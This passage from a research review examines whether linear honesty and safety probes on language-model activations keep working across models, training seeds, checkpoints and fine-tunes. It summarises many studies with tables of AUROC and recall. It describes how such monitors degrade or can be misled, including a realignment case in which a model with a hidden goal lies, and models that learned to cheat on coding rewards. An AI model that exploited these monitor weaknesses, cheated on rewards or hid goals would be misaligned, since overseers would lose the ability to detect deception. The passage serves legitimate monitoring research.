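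The dispute is still open. *What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (2026) notes that the two kinds of measure differ in scale and in what they compare, which makes the contrast hard to interpret. Shi, Han and colleagues (2026), in *From Plato to Aristotle*, traced much of the loss of the CKA trend to correcting the best score over all pairs of layers. When they compared fixed layers, using Huh and colleagues' preprocessing, corrected CKA still tended to rise with model size in all four families they tested.

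Shi and colleagues also included four pairs of Pythia-410M models that differ only in training seed. They measured how many of an example's ten nearest neighbours two models share as the test set grew from 256 to 16,384 examples. A larger set makes the test stricter because the ten nearest neighbours are then closer to the example. Overlap fell by about 90% between vision and language models but hardly changed between Pythia seeds, so the Pythia models match even on fine distinctions between similar examples.

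Agreement on neighbours is weaker than agreement on angles, and Shi and colleagues give a reason why two seeds might agree on neighbours but not angles. A network's final layer can compensate for any invertible change to the representation before it, including one that stretches some directions and so changes the angles. In linear autoencoders trained with plain gradient descent, none of their 48 pairs of runs at any finite sample size agreed on distances to within the set tolerance. With weight decay, a penalty that pulls weights towards zero, the runs agreed reliably once they had enough data. This suggests that anchored probes could transfer well between seeds under one training recipe and poorly under another. However, a transformer is much more complicated than a linear autoencoder, and its normalisation layers restrict which of these changes are possible.

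Some similarity between models may have little to do with learning. *Convergence Without Understanding* reports an average CKA of 0.864 between language models with random weights and 0.612 between trained ones. Two seeds of one architecture might therefore look alike partly because they share a design, and we could infer little from that similarity about how either one represents honesty.

### Moving probes between six language models

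In *Relative Representations Enable Portable White-Box Monitoring Across Language Models* (2026), Bakker and Louizos tested whether anchored probes carry over between language models. They used six models with 3 to 8 billion parameters: two Llama, one Mistral and three Qwen. Each model served in turn as the target for probes from the other five.

Bakker and Louizos joined the activations from all layers into one long vector before computing the angles. For Llama-3.1-8B, this vector has 131,072 entries, which the anchors reduce to 300 or 600 angles. Joining the layers avoids having to match layers between models. Bakker and Louizos did not rescale the layers first, so layers with larger activations have more influence.

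The probes had three kinds of task:

- **Trivia.** The model reads a multiple-choice question from TruthfulQA, SciQ (science questions) or MMLU (here, general knowledge). Just before it answers, one probe predicts which option it will pick, and another predicts which option is correct.
- **Safety.** The model responds to prompts from two collections, BeaverTails and Toxic-chat. A separate classifier, Llama Guard, labels each response safe or unsafe, and the probe predicts that label from the model's activations.
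- **Mathematics.** The probe looks at the first 128 tokens of a solution and predicts whether the final answer will be correct. Several of the six models solved too few problems for this task, so Bakker and Louizos used a separate pool of four.

The table gives AUROC. The "average source" column gives the mean across all the other models, each used as the source. For the last column, Bakker and Louizos chose the source whose probe worked best on the remaining source models, without using labels from the target.

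| Task | Ordinary probe, same model | Anchored probe, same model | Anchored, average source | Anchored, chosen source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct answer, TruthfulQA (two options) | 0.894 | 0.891 | 0.725 | 0.731 |
| Correct answer, MMLU (two options) | 0.948 | 0.962 | 0.959 | 0.962 |
| Correct answer, SciQ (two options) | 0.992 | 0.994 | 0.992 | 0.993 |
| Unsafe response, BeaverTails | 0.965 | 0.949 | 0.811 | 0.864 |
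| Unsafe response, Toxic-chat | 0.886 | 0.875 | 0.816 | 0.836 |
| Correct solution, MATH-500 | 0.779 | 0.818 | 0.752 | 0.780 |

Replacing thousands of activation entries with a few hundred angles cost little within one model, and on the mathematics task it helped. To summarise transfer, Bakker and Louizos calculated how much of the AUROC above chance survived the move:

retention = (transferred AUROC − 0.5) / (same-model AUROC − 0.5)

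When the source model could be chosen from several labelled models, retention averaged 99.1% for the option the model will pick, 90.7% for the correct option, 85.0% for safety and 88.1% for mathematics. Without that choice, retention calculated from the published scores was about 89% for the correct option, 76% for safety and 79% for mathematics. An evaluator with labels for only one earlier model should expect retention closer to these lower figures.

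These results depended on anchors. Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B have the same width and number of layers, so an ordinary probe from one can run on the other without modification. Ordinary probes transferred this way had an average AUROC of 0.480 on trivia and 0.497 on safety, near the chance level of 0.5. Individual trivia scores ranged from 0.196 to 0.695, which unrelated directions can produce. Anchored probes averaged 0.940 on the same trivia transfers.

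Bakker and Louizos also tested how accurately the anchors must be matched between models. They hid which anchor was which and tried to match them across two models using only the distances between anchors. This recovered 20.7% of the matches, compared with 0.16% by chance. Safety probes had an AUROC of 0.790 with the recovered matching and 0.832 with the true matching, so the method still works when many anchors are mismatched.

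### Where transfer failed

The worst trivia result was on TruthfulQA with two options, where AUROC fell from 0.891 to 0.731, a retention of 59%. Most of the loss came from one target, Llama-3.2-3B. A probe fitted on that model did well, but probes from the other five averaged 0.464 on it.

Llama-3.2-3B was also the least accurate model on TruthfulQA, at 55.8%. Across all trivia datasets and target models, the rank correlation between a model's accuracy and the AUROC of probes fitted on other models was 0.976. Size made a similar difference in a separate MMLU experiment, where a probe fitted on a 1-billion-parameter Llama model scored 0.948 on a 70-billion-parameter one, but a probe fitted on the larger model scored only 0.505 on the smaller.

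Mathematics probes failed on GPT-OSS-20B, an open-weight OpenAI model from outside the pool, with an AUROC of 0.524. Anchored probes trained on GPT-OSS itself reached 0.787, so the model represented the difference in a form that a linear probe could use, but the probes trained on other models did not detect it. Trivia probes did transfer to GPT-OSS, averaging 0.944 for the correct option. GPT-OSS is a mixture-of-experts model, which sends each token through only some of its parts. Bakker and Louizos mention this as a possible cause of the mathematics failure but could not separate it from other differences.

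Transfer could also work in one direction and fail in the other. On BeaverTails, a probe fitted on Llama-3.1-8B scored 0.829 on Mistral-7B, while a probe fitted on Mistral-7B scored 0.429 on Llama-3.1-8B. The BeaverTails figures are noisy because each test set had about 200 responses, and only about four (2%) of Qwen2.5-3B's were unsafe. But the Mistral probe did badly on most other targets too.

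Losses are larger when a monitor must raise few false alarms. At a false-positive rate of 10%, moving the probe to another model lowered recall by 10 to 19 percentage points on the safety and mathematics tasks, even with a chosen source model.

| Task | AUROC, same model | AUROC, transferred | Recall, same model | Recall, transferred |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BeaverTails | 0.949 | 0.864 | 82.0% | 63.5% |
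| Toxic-chat | 0.875 | 0.836 | 65.9% | 53.0% |
| MATH-500 | 0.818 | 0.780 | 49.1% | 38.7% |

On TruthfulQA with two options, recall after transfer was only 34%. Work on deception often uses a stricter false-positive rate of 1%. These recall figures also assume a threshold that gives exactly 10% false positives on the target model, so they don't show whether the source model's threshold would work there.

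A side experiment suggests that it might not. When Bakker and Louizos replaced the linear safety probe with a small neural network, transferred AUROC was only 0.577 on BeaverTails and 0.629 on Toxic-chat. Rescaling the angles with the target model's own anchors raised these scores to 0.765 and 0.780. The average or spread of the angles evidently differs between models, which can move a linear probe's scores past a fixed threshold, as in model C above.

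Bakker and Louizos compared transfer with several measures of how similar two models' geometry was, including CKA, and found that none reliably predicted transfer for an individual pair. An evaluator would need labelled examples from the new model to find out whether the probe had failed, but the reason for moving the probe was to avoid needing them.

### Correct answers and chosen answers

The trivia results seem most relevant to honesty, because a probe that identifies the correct option resembles a truth probe. But such a probe could do well on either dataset by detecting which option the model was about to pick, since the models answered 95.8% of the two-option SciQ questions and 87.4% of the MMLU questions correctly. The probes for the chosen option transferred almost perfectly.

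TruthfulQA separates the two possibilities better, because the models got only 68.8% of its questions right. A probe that read only the chosen answer would have an AUROC of about 0.69 there. Probes tested on the model they were fitted on reached 0.891, so they used more than the chosen answer. Transferred probes reached 0.731, so what carried over may have been mainly the chosen answer. That would also explain the close link between transfer and the target model's accuracy, although less accurate models may instead represent the correct answer differently.

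Bakker and Louizos did not test this explanation. It matters for honesty because when a model lies about something it knows, its answer differs from its belief, and a probe for the chosen answer would track the lie. Jayabahu's probes fitted only on conversations with allies had the same ambiguity. A better test would transfer probes between models using questions where each model knows the answer but has a reason to give a different one.

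### From different models to different seeds

If a probe can transfer from Llama to Qwen, it can probably transfer between two seeds of Llama, which would share their data, architecture and training method. Llama and Qwen differ in all of these. Some of the failures above also have likely causes that should not arise between seeds, such as a much weaker target model or a pair in which only one model is a mixture-of-experts. Seeds of one model usually have similar accuracy, and they have the same architecture.

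The safety results offer some evidence that probes transfer better within a model family than between families. The average AUROC of transferred probes was 0.849 within families and 0.808 between them. Matching recovered 21% of hidden anchors within families and 10% between families on BeaverTails, and 47% and 5% on Toxic-chat. However, the models within a family differed in size, and the comparison rests on few pairs.

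Bakker and Louizos froze anchored probes for unsafe prompts, then fine-tuned the underlying Qwen models to refuse harmful requests. The probes lost at most 0.012 AUROC on the 7-billion-parameter model and at most 0.042 on the smaller one. Fine-tuning starts from the original model's weights, unlike a second pretraining run, so the loss between pretraining seeds could well be larger.

Whether a probe transfers can depend on the feature it detects, even between models trained on the same text. *Transferring Linear Features Across Language Models With Model Stitching* (2025) uses a learned map between two models' activations instead of anchors. Probes moved from a Pythia model with 70 million parameters to one with 160 million worked reasonably well on most of eight datasets. They failed on the programming-code and language-identification datasets, but refitting them on the larger model restored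 their performance. Transfer might work better between two seeds of equal size.

Underspecification is another reason for doubt. Training probably puts tighter constraints on the features that help a model answer trivia questions than on how it represents its own deception. McCoy and colleagues' copies of BERT started from the same pretrained weights and still differed widely on one kind of sentence. Two seeds could agree more closely than Llama and Qwen do on most features and still differ on the one that a deception probe needs.

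The error bars in Bakker and Louizos's results don't measure variation between training runs, because their three seeds change the data split, the anchors and the probe's fit but not the monitored models. Measuring it on existing model families would take fairly little compute and data, since each extra training run needs only one pass over the anchors and enough labelled examples to score the probe. Truth labels could be the same for every run, but for deception probes a researcher would first have to establish what each model believes.

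## Do honesty probes keep working on later checkpoints and fine-tunes?

An old probe is more likely to work on a later checkpoint or fine-tune of the same model than on a model pretrained from scratch, because the later version starts from the earlier weights. Truth probes fitted on one base model kept nearly all their accuracy on its chat versions, at least for simple factual statements. Probes for other safety properties often got worse after light fine-tuning, but refitting usually restored them. There is much less evidence on lies than on factual statements.

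### When a truth signal appears in pretraining

*Probing the Geometry of Truth* found no readable truth direction in a network with random weights, so the direction must form during training. *Emergence of Linear Truth Encodings in Language Models* (Ravfogel, Yehudai and colleagues, 2025) offers one explanation for why it forms. Its premise is that false statements tend to appear near other false statements. For example, a text that calls the moon landing a hoax is more likely than most to add that the Earth is flat. A model that represents whether the text so far is true can therefore predict the next words better, which lowers its training loss.

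They looked for this pattern in 2,913 news articles in which annotators had marked whether each event certainly happened or certainly did not. Events that did not happen made up 2.09% of the total. Two events from the same article both failed to happen 0.09% of the time, about twice the 0.044% expected if such events were scattered at random. This support is indirect, because an article can mention an event that did not happen without saying anything false, as when it correctly reports that a strike was cancelled.

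To study the mechanism, they trained small transformers on invented facts. Each example has four tokens, x y x′ y′, which stand for a subject, its attribute, a second subject and its attribute. With probability ρ, both attributes are correct. Otherwise both are random. A model that has memorised the facts can check the first pair and adjust its prediction of y′. If there are very many possible attributes, this lowers the average loss on y′ by

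H(ρ) = −ρ log ρ − (1 − ρ) log(1 − ρ)

The benefit is largest when half the examples are true. When 99% are true, it is only 8% of that maximum.

In the simplest version, with one attention layer, truth becomes readable through cancellation. Leaving out scale factors, the two tokens of the first pair contribute

from the subject: g(x) − x

from the attribute: g⁻¹(y) − y

where g(x) is the correct attribute of x and g⁻¹(y) is the subject that y belongs to. In a true pair, y = g(x), so the contributions add up to zero. In a false pair nothing cancels, which makes the activation longer.

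A linear probe can't detect a vector's length directly, but the model's normalisation step divides every entry by that length. False pairs produce longer vectors, so entries that were the same in every example, such as the marker for a token's position, become smaller after a false pair than after a true one. If all scale factors are 1 and attention averages the two contributions, the position marker is 0.71 after a true pair and 0.58 after a false one. Ravfogel and colleagues prove that without normalisation, no linear probe could separate true from false pairs in this model.

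They then trained transformers with every part trainable, on data in which 99% of the examples were true. A one-layer model memorised the facts within about 1,000 batches, but the truth signal appeared only after about 7,500, and quite abruptly. In models with more layers, the signal appeared at both the first attribute and the second subject in some runs, and only at the second subject in others. A probe that reads the first attribute would work on some of these models and fail on others, though the runs may have differed in more than the seed.

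The signal develops more gradually in a real language model. Ravfogel and colleagues gave checkpoints of Pythia-6.9B a statement preceded by other statements that were either all true or all false. At each checkpoint, they fitted a probe to distinguish the two contexts and measured how often the model completed the last statement correctly.

| Training step | Correct completions | Probe AUROC |
|---|---|---|
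| 0 | 0% | 0.383 |
| 1,000 | 1% | 0.467 |
| 3,000 | 24% | 0.587 |
| 20,000 | 66% | 0.754 |
| 60,000 | 77% | 0.802 |
| 120,000 | 84% | 0.835 |
| 130,000 | 86% | 0.783 |
| 143,000 | 88% | 0.831 |

An untrained network should score about 0.5, so the score of 0.383 at step 0 suggests that these figures can be off by about 0.1. The dip at step 130,000 may therefore be noise. Ravfogel and colleagues found no evidence that normalisation creates the signal in this model, where the signal built up over many layers, so the toy mechanism is only one way a truth direction could form.

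Newer models show the same improvement. *Scaling Laws for Safety Probes* (2026) used a million labels to fit truth probes to checkpoints of OLMo-3, an open model family. For the 7-billion-parameter model, probe error fell from 0.286 after 10,000 steps to 0.151 after the first stage of pretraining and 0.111 in the released base model. Post-training lowered it further. A probe for factual truth should therefore do at least as well when refitted on a later checkpoint.

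These studies refitted the probe each time. *Fast and Accurate Probing of In-Training LLMs' Downstream Performances* (2026) instead tested early probes on later pretraining checkpoints, though its probes predict benchmark performance, not honesty. On Apertus-8B, another open model, their AUROC on later checkpoints was 0.716 to 0.768. A version that adds LoRA matrices to the monitored model transferred less well. Its AUROC fell from 0.67 to 0.56 in one transfer, because those matrices depend on weights that keep changing.

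### From a base model to its chat versions

Developers turn a base model into a chat model through post-training, which usually begins with supervised fine-tuning (SFT) on example conversations and continues with training on preferences or rewards. In *How Post-Training Reshapes LLMs*, Du, Li and colleagues (2025) tested truth probes from one stage on models from another. They compared the base version of Llama-3.1-8B with Meta's finished chat version, Instruct, and with a version that had only been through SFT.

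They used six sets of simple true and false statements. For each set, they fitted a difference-in-means probe on the other five and tested it on that set. The table compares the accuracy of a probe fitted on the chat model with that of a probe fitted on the base model and applied unchanged to the chat model.

| Statements about | SFT, own probe | SFT, base probe | Instruct, own probe | Instruct, base probe |
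|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cities | 84.5% | 85.3% | 94.7% | 95.9% |
| Spanish–English translations | 98.5% | 98.9% | 95.2% | 98.9% |
| Inventors | 92.0% | 93.1% | 88.7% | 92.2% |
| Classes of animal | 96.0% | 95.6% | 98.8% | 96.5% |
| Chemical symbols | 94.9% | 97.0% | 96.2% | 95.1% |
| General facts | 77.6% | 77.7% | 82.5% | 80.9% |

The base probe did better than the model's own probe in eight of the twelve comparisons and never trailed it by more than 2.3 points. Adding the base model's truth direction to the chat models' activations, or subtracting it, also switched their answers between "TRUE" and "FALSE" about as readily as using their own directions did.

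Refusal directions, by contrast, transferred poorly from the base model to the Instruct model. Du and colleagues computed a refusal direction in each model from harmful and harmless prompts. Removing the Instruct model's own direction from its activations cut its refusals of harmful prompts from 98% to 1%, while removing the base model's direction cut them only to 95%. Adding the Instruct model's own direction made it refuse every harmless prompt in the test, while adding the base model's direction made it refuse 8%. A likely reason is that a base model seldom refuses anything, so post-training has to build most of that behaviour, whereas a model learns facts mainly in pretraining.

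For the truth result, each prompt contained four worked examples, and the probe read the last token before the model answered "TRUE" or "FALSE". The probe could therefore have detected the upcoming answer instead of what the model represents as true. These differ when the model lies, which limits what the result shows about honesty.

### Truthful attention heads within a model family

One reason for this stability may be that fine-tuning leaves much of a network almost unchanged. *The Truth Stays in the Family* (Choi, Choi and colleagues, 2026) studied which attention heads carry information about truthfulness. Each head received a truth score, which is how accurately a linear probe on that head's output alone distinguishes answers supported by a supplied text or image from made-up ones. The researchers then correlated the scores of corresponding heads in two models.

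Within two model families, based on Vicuna-7B and Qwen2.5, the correlations between a language model and descendants that also process images were 0.77 to 0.98. When the Vicuna models were scored on different datasets, the correlations were 0.51 to 0.64. Between Vicuna and Mistral-7B, which comes from a separate pretraining run, they were 0.04 to 0.08. The attention-head weights were also closer within the Vicuna family, with an average difference of about 0.03 between Vicuna and its descendants, compared with 1.01 between Vicuna and Mistral.

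Choi and colleagues also suggest that truthful heads survive fine-tuning because they are in middle and later layers, which change less. Their evidence for this is weaker. In one descendant, 16 of the 20 most truthful heads were in layers 10 to 31, but those are 22 of the model's 32 layers, so an even spread would put about 14 of the 20 there.

Heads within a layer are numbered arbitrarily, so head 5 in one model has no particular relation to head 5 in a separately trained one. The near-zero correlation with Mistral therefore doesn't mean that Mistral lacks truthful heads. Two pretraining seeds of one architecture would probably also show a low correlation, even if a refitted probe worked equally well on both. Choi and colleagues refitted their probes for every model, so the correlations show that the information stays in the same heads, but not that its direction stays the same. Their scores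 measure whether an answer matches its source, which is closer to detecting made-up content than deception.

### Post-training and sycophantic lying

Even if probes can still detect factual truth after post-training, other kinds of honesty may relate to it differently. Ying and colleagues trained probes on fictional, logical, empirical and definitional truth, then tested them on sycophantic lying. AUROC was 0.74 in the base versions of two Llama models, with 70 and 8 billion parameters, but 0.62 and 0.59 respectively in the chat versions. They trained and tested each probe on the same model, so the drop cannot come from moving a probe between models.

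They interpret this as post-training pushing sycophantic lying away from other kinds of truth, which may help explain why chat models are more sycophantic. The effect was less robust in two Qwen models, where it appeared only with a much stronger penalty on large probe weights. Even the AUROC of 0.74 in the base models would be too low for most monitoring. But the result shows that a good score on factual statements after an update is weak evidence that the probe still detects other kinds of lie.

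To compare probe directions, Ying and colleagues used a version of cosine similarity that takes the variance of the activations into account:

cos_Σ(w₁, w₂) = (w₁ᵀ Σ w₂) / √[(w₁ᵀ Σ w₁)(w₂ᵀ Σ w₂)]

Here Σ is the covariance matrix of the test activations, which records how much each entry varies and how the entries vary together. Suppose activations have two uncorrelated entries, with variances of 1 and 0.01, and the probes are w₁ = (1, 3) and w₂ = (1, −3). Their ordinary cosine is (1 − 9)/10 = −0.8, so they seem to point in nearly opposite directions. Their weighted cosine is (1 − 0.09)/(1 + 0.09) = 0.83. The probes' weights differ only on the entry that hardly varies, so they score most responses alike.

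The weighted cosine equals the correlation between the two probes' scores on the test data. Across pairs of datasets in Llama-3.3-70B, it accounted for 98% of the variation in AUROC (R² = 0.98) when a probe trained on one dataset was tested on the other, compared with 56% for ordinary cosine similarity. The close fit makes sense, because a probe whose scores track those of a probe fitted to the test data will rank the responses in much the same way. Computing the weighted cosine requires that second probe, and therefore labels for the test data. The 98% figure comes from different datasets in one model, and might not hold for one dataset across several checkpoints.

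As the example shows, an old probe can still work even if refitting it gives a rotated direction. An evaluator who compares the two probes by ordinary cosine could wrongly conclude that the old one has failed. *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation* (2026) reports that harmful-prompt probes from base models still worked on distilled successors, which developers train on another model's outputs, even though the representation had measurably changed.

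### Frozen and refitted probes during reinforcement learning

Reinforcement learning trains a model by rewarding what it does, such as writing code that passes tests. In *Decodable In-Context State and Model Output Across Training*, Ravulapalli and Chadha (2026) followed both a frozen and a refitted probe through this kind of training. Their probes measure binding, the ability to track which items belong together. The model reads a list that pairs names with tasks, then distracting text, and must say which task belongs to one of the names.

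As OLMo-3-7B trained on coding rewards, the accuracy of a probe fitted to the base model and then frozen fell from 0.864 to 0.714. A probe refitted at each checkpoint fell to 0.792, so refitting recovered about half of the loss. The remaining loss could mean the information itself became harder to read, though Ravulapalli and Chadha caution that their comparison can't separate rotation from lost information. The figures come from one training run.

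In a different model, OLMo-2-7B, supervised fine-tuning made binding easier to read, raising accuracy from 0.787 to 0.953 with the same procedure applied at each stage. Accuracy then levelled off during later post-training. During pretraining, the Pythia models with at least a billion parameters learned to represent bindings in a form a probe could read, but those with 160 and 410 million did not do so reliably. The PolyPythias stop at 410 million parameters, so some properties may be impossible to study across their seeds.

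Results closer to honesty are mixed. In *Honesty Is a Race* (2026), a frozen probe still gave a usable signal after reinforcement learning had driven models to return the same verdict every time. The paper also describes work by Nabi in which a common reinforcement-learning method rotated a probe's direction, but a refitted probe was as accurate as before. It also cites a study by Taufeeque and colleagues of models that learned to cheat when trained on coding rewards. A refitted probe for the coding task could still tell cheating from honest code, but refitted probes for deception in general did much worse.

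Jayabahu cites a score of 0.261 from that last study, well below chance, although the training never used the probe. As in the game with allies and rivals, a probe can score that low by ranking responses in the wrong order, so the score does not show that the information is gone. Training that uses a detector's score as its target is different because it can reward the model for changing what the detector reads. However, refitting the probe made no meaningful difference over three seeds in *Scaling Trends for Lie Detector Oversight in Preference Learning* (2026).

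### Twelve updates to two chat models

Duan tested frozen probes over a much wider range of updates to two chat models, Gemma-2-2B-it and Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. The probes monitored four properties of a prompt, none of which concerns honesty: whether it is harmful, whether it contains personal information, whether it describes a high-stakes situation, and whether it is truly unsafe or only resembles an unsafe request (which Duan calls refusal-compliance).

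Five of the twelve updates were forms of quantisation, which stores a model's numbers at lower precision to save memory. Three were LoRA fine-tunes, for general instructions, safety and removing personal information. Another three merged these LoRA changes into the model's weights. The last was QLoRA, which fine-tunes a quantised model.

Each probe read one of six layers, and Duan fitted it five times, each on a different random sample of 85% of its training data. The full grid has 2 models × 4 properties × 12 updates × 6 layers × 5 samples, or 2,880 cells. Duan completed 2,520, because three of the quantised versions did not exist for Gemma.

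| Update | Cells | Median change in AUROC | AUROC fell by 0.05 or more | AUROC fell below 0.70 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard quantisation | 480 | −0.002 | 1.5% | 0% |
| Weight-only quantisation | 240 | −0.006 | 3.3% | 0% |
| Activation-aware quantisation | 120 | −0.006 | 0.8% | 0% |
| LoRA | 720 | −0.037 | 43.3% | 13.8% |
| Merged LoRA | 720 | −0.038 | 43.2% | 13.8% |
| QLoRA | 240 | −0.057 | 53.8% | 13.8% |

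Quantisation is meant to preserve a model's outputs, and it seems to leave the activations nearly unchanged too. Fine-tuning has no such constraint, and QLoRA did the most damage in the middle layers, where many honesty probes are applied.

The property made as much difference as the update. The next table includes both quantised and fine-tuned models.

| Property | Median original AUROC | Median change in AUROC | Median change in recall at 1% false positives | AUROC fell by 0.05 or more |
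|---|---|---|---|---|
| Personal information | 0.848 | −0.089 | −6.7 points | 57% |
| Harmful prompt | 0.946 | −0.024 | −10.0 points | 36% |
| High stakes | 0.983 | −0.014 | −11.7 points | 21% |
| Refusal-compliance | 0.993 | −0.005 | −3.3 points | 8% |

For harmful prompts, AUROC fell by only 0.024, but recall fell by 10 points. The recall figure assumes the threshold was reset after the update, and keeping the old threshold could do worse.

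### How much of the variation comes from training runs

All 1,680 fine-tuned cells come from only eight fine-tuning runs, three with LoRA and one with QLoRA on each model. The five seeds only change which examples the probe learns from, and merging a LoRA adapter (the matrices that LoRA adds) doesn't retrain anything. Duan's confidence interval for the rate of large drops after LoRA, 39.8% to 47.0%, treats all 720 cells as independent, so it is too narrow for predicting the rate in another set of fine-tunes.

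In a smaller check that varied the training run, Duan trained the safety adapter with three seeds and compared the median change in AUROC. The largest range across seeds was 0.024, so the damage did not come from one unlucky run. That range is still about two-thirds of the median drop of 0.037 after LoRA, and a median can hide larger differences at particular layers. With only three seeds, the true spread could also be wider. All three runs started from the same chat model, so the check does not cover variation from pretraining.

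Duan's main probes read the last token of the prompt, while a deception probe usually reads the model's response. In 12 cells where Duan compared the two, AUROC fell by 0.082 for response probes and by 0.030 for prompt probes. The main figures may therefore understate how quickly a deception probe would go out of date.

### Repairing a frozen probe

In a subset of 42 cells, refitting the probe on the updated model recovered a median of 98.1% of the lost performance. In most cases, the updated model still encoded the information, but the old probe was no longer aligned with it.

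Refitting needs labels, so Duan also tested a repair that does without them. The procedure runs the same unlabelled prompts through the old and updated models, which gives pairs of activations h and h′. It then looks for a matrix A that makes Ah′ as close as possible to h, and applies the old probe to the result:

s = w · (Ah′) + b

If the update had only rotated the activations, so that h′ = Qh, the matrix A = Q⁻¹ would undo the change and restore every response's original score.

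Duan tested realignment on 216 cells. In 105 of them, the probe had not deteriorated enough to need repair. Realignment repaired the other 111, where a repair meant recovering at least half of the lost AUROC or bringing it back above 0.70. That standard is lenient, but typical results were well above it. Probes for personal information returned to an AUROC of 0.853–0.861, compared with 0.855 before the update. Random rotations and matrices fitted on mismatched pairs made performance much worse, so the repair depended on matching the two models' activations correctly. When Bakker and Louizos followed Duan's set-up, the AUROC of anchored probes carried over from another model changed by only about 0.01.

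Realignment could be riskier for honesty, because whether a response is a lie depends on the model. If an update gives a model a hidden goal and both versions deny having one, a matrix fitted on that pair of denials would make the new model's lie look like the old model's honest answer. Fitting the matrix on text unrelated to the goal should reduce this risk, but Duan's four properties depend only on the prompt, so this kind of failure could not have appeared in that study.

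Duan also trained a model to predict which probes an update would damage, using information available before the update, such as the layer and the original AUROC. Its predictions had an average rank correlation of 0.72 with the actual changes on types of update left out of its training data, compared with 0.58 for the best simple baseline. The advantage was small on a language model left out of the training data, with correlations of 0.67 and 0.64. Duan therefore suggests using the predictions to decide which probes to recheck first, not as a substitute for rechecking.

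### Why some probes last longer than others

Du and colleagues' truth probes worked almost as well after full post-training as before it, yet nearly half of Duan's fine-tuned cells lost 0.05 or more after much lighter training. These results are compatible because the information mostly survived in both studies. How well the old probe's direction and threshold still fit that information varied with the combination of the property probed and the update.

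The refusal direction changed almost completely between Llama's base and chat versions, but refusal-compliance was the most stable property in Duan's study, even after fine-tuning on safety data. The two studies measured different things, since a direction that separates two kinds of prompt need not be the one that makes a model refuse. Duan also started from chat models that already refused, so the updates adjusted an existing behaviour instead of creating it. By the same reasoning, an honesty probe might keep working after fine-tuning on medical questions but fail after fine-tuning that gives the model a new reason to deceive.

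Duan suggests that probes for personal information are fragile because they rely on directions along which activations vary little, which fine-tuning can easily disturb. If so, honesty probes may be fragile too, because Ying and colleagues found that truth also lay in low-variance directions when the statements were varied and carefully matched. Du and colleagues' small losses may be a best case, because their statements were short and formulaic and the prompt asked directly whether each was true, which probably made truth stand out more in the activations.

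A stable direction also doesn't guarantee a stable threshold. Shire and Kim found that frozen safety probes can fail at their existing threshold after a model update. Du and colleagues reported accuracy and Ying and colleagues reported AUROC, but neither metric shows how many false alarms an old threshold would raise on honest conversations with an updated chat model.

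## How much does detectability depend on the fine-tuning seed, and how much on the recipe?

When researchers fine-tune one starting model several times and change only the seed, detection methods usually work about equally well on every copy. Changing the recipe, such as the training method or the data, can make the same hidden behaviour easy to find in one copy and very hard to find in another. The evidence on seeds is much weaker than the evidence on recipes, because it comes mostly from sets of three runs and many scores are so close to the top or bottom of the scale that they had little room to differ.

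### Sixty-one models with three harmless habits

Szablewski, Konar-Steenberg and colleagues (2026) made the most systematic comparison in *The Model Organism Lottery*. They built 61 model organisms from two small open models, OLMo2-1B and Gemma-3-1B, each with one of three harmless habits. Some act as if eight false facts about baking cakes were true, some favour Italian dishes whenever food comes up, and some mention submarines in any conversation about the military.

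They used three basic methods to add a habit to a finished chat model:

- **Transcript training** is supervised fine-tuning on conversations that show the habit.
- **Document training** is supervised fine-tuning on invented documents, such as news articles and advertisements, that contain the habit indirectly.
- **Preference training** uses direct preference optimisation (DPO), which takes pairs of responses and makes the preferred one more likely relative to the other.

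Six recipes come from running each method with and without an equal amount of unrelated data. The seventh, integrated DPO, works the habit into the data for OLMo's original preference training, so it has no separate fine-tuning step. This is closer to how a deployed model might pick up an unwanted behaviour.

A model that shows its habit more often may be easier to detect for that reason alone. The team measured how often each model showed the habit on prompts that should trigger it, then adjusted the learning rate and the amount of data to match the rates across versions. On held-out prompts, nearly all versions had rates within 6 percentage points of the integrated version's. On unrelated prompts, the habit appeared in only 0.14% of responses on average. The team also checked whether a language model could guess the habit from ordinary outputs. It often could for the OLMo submarine models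 trained on documents, so the main results exclude them.

They then tried to find the habits with four methods, which by default all use the difference between the organism's activations and those of the model it came from:

- **Activation oracles** are language models trained to answer questions about another model's activations. The score is how often an investigator model that doesn't know the habit can identify it this way.
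- **Steering** adds the average activation difference to the model's activations as it writes about something else. An investigator model compares the result with normal text and guesses the habit, and a judge rates the guess from 1 to 5.
- **The logit lens** converts the activation difference into the tokens it would make more likely. The score is the probability that falls on tokens related to the habit.
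- **The Jacobian lens** does the same but corrects for the way representations change from layer to layer.

These methods search for an unknown habit without labelled examples, unlike an honesty probe, which is trained to detect one property defined by its labels. The results therefore show how much a recipe affects the traces a behaviour leaves in activations, but not how much it would change an honesty probe's AUROC.

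### Three data orders and seven recipes

To test the effect of chance, Szablewski and colleagues retrained all seven OLMo versions of the cake habit with two more orderings of the training data. The scores of almost all the versions hardly changed, and even the exceptions varied much less across orderings than scores did across training methods.

They point out a weakness in this test. They had the resources to repeat only the cake habit, which is hard to detect with these methods. Suppose a new data order multiplies the odds of detection by 2.7. A detection rate of 50% would rise to 73%, which would be easy to notice, but a rate of 2% would rise only to 5%. The three orderings could therefore agree closely even if the seed has an effect that would be large for a more detectable habit.

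The recipe made a large difference even though the strength of the habit was matched. The study also included 96 distilled "students", each made by training a fresh model on an organism's responses. Each student started from the other base model, because with a shared base model, subliminal learning might have passed on more than the visible habit. The table shows how often the activation-oracle method identified the habit.

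| Models | Habit identified |
|---|---|
| Organisms trained directly, all recipes | 41.1% |
| Organisms trained with integrated DPO | 10.8% |
| Students, all teachers | 16.3% |
| Students of transcript-trained teachers | 28.9% |
| Students of document-trained teachers | 21.7% |
| Students of DPO teachers | 5.6% |

The team suggests that the unnatural style of the fine-tuning data makes some organisms easy to read. A student learns only from its teacher's ordinary responses, so it wouldn't pick up that trace.

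Integrated DPO usually produced habits that were among the hardest for activation oracles and steering to detect. No other recipe made habits consistently easy or hard to detect. Mixing in unrelated data substantially lowered oracle accuracy in two of eight OLMo comparisons, raised it in two and made little difference in four. Using a language model to regenerate the training data for the submarine habit generally made the habit harder to detect, though the behaviour was as strong as before. Switching from OLMo to Gemma preserved the ranking of recipes for some habits and changed it for others.

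One result suggests that honesty probes may be less sensitive to the recipe than these figures imply. When the oracles read the Italian-food models' activations without subtracting the original model's, their scores were roughly the same for every recipe, whereas the scores differed greatly with the subtraction. An honesty probe normally reads one model on its own, so it may miss traces of the recipe that the subtraction reveals. But the methods also did worse overall without the subtraction, which could have narrowed the differences between recipes.

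### Equal habits in unequal models

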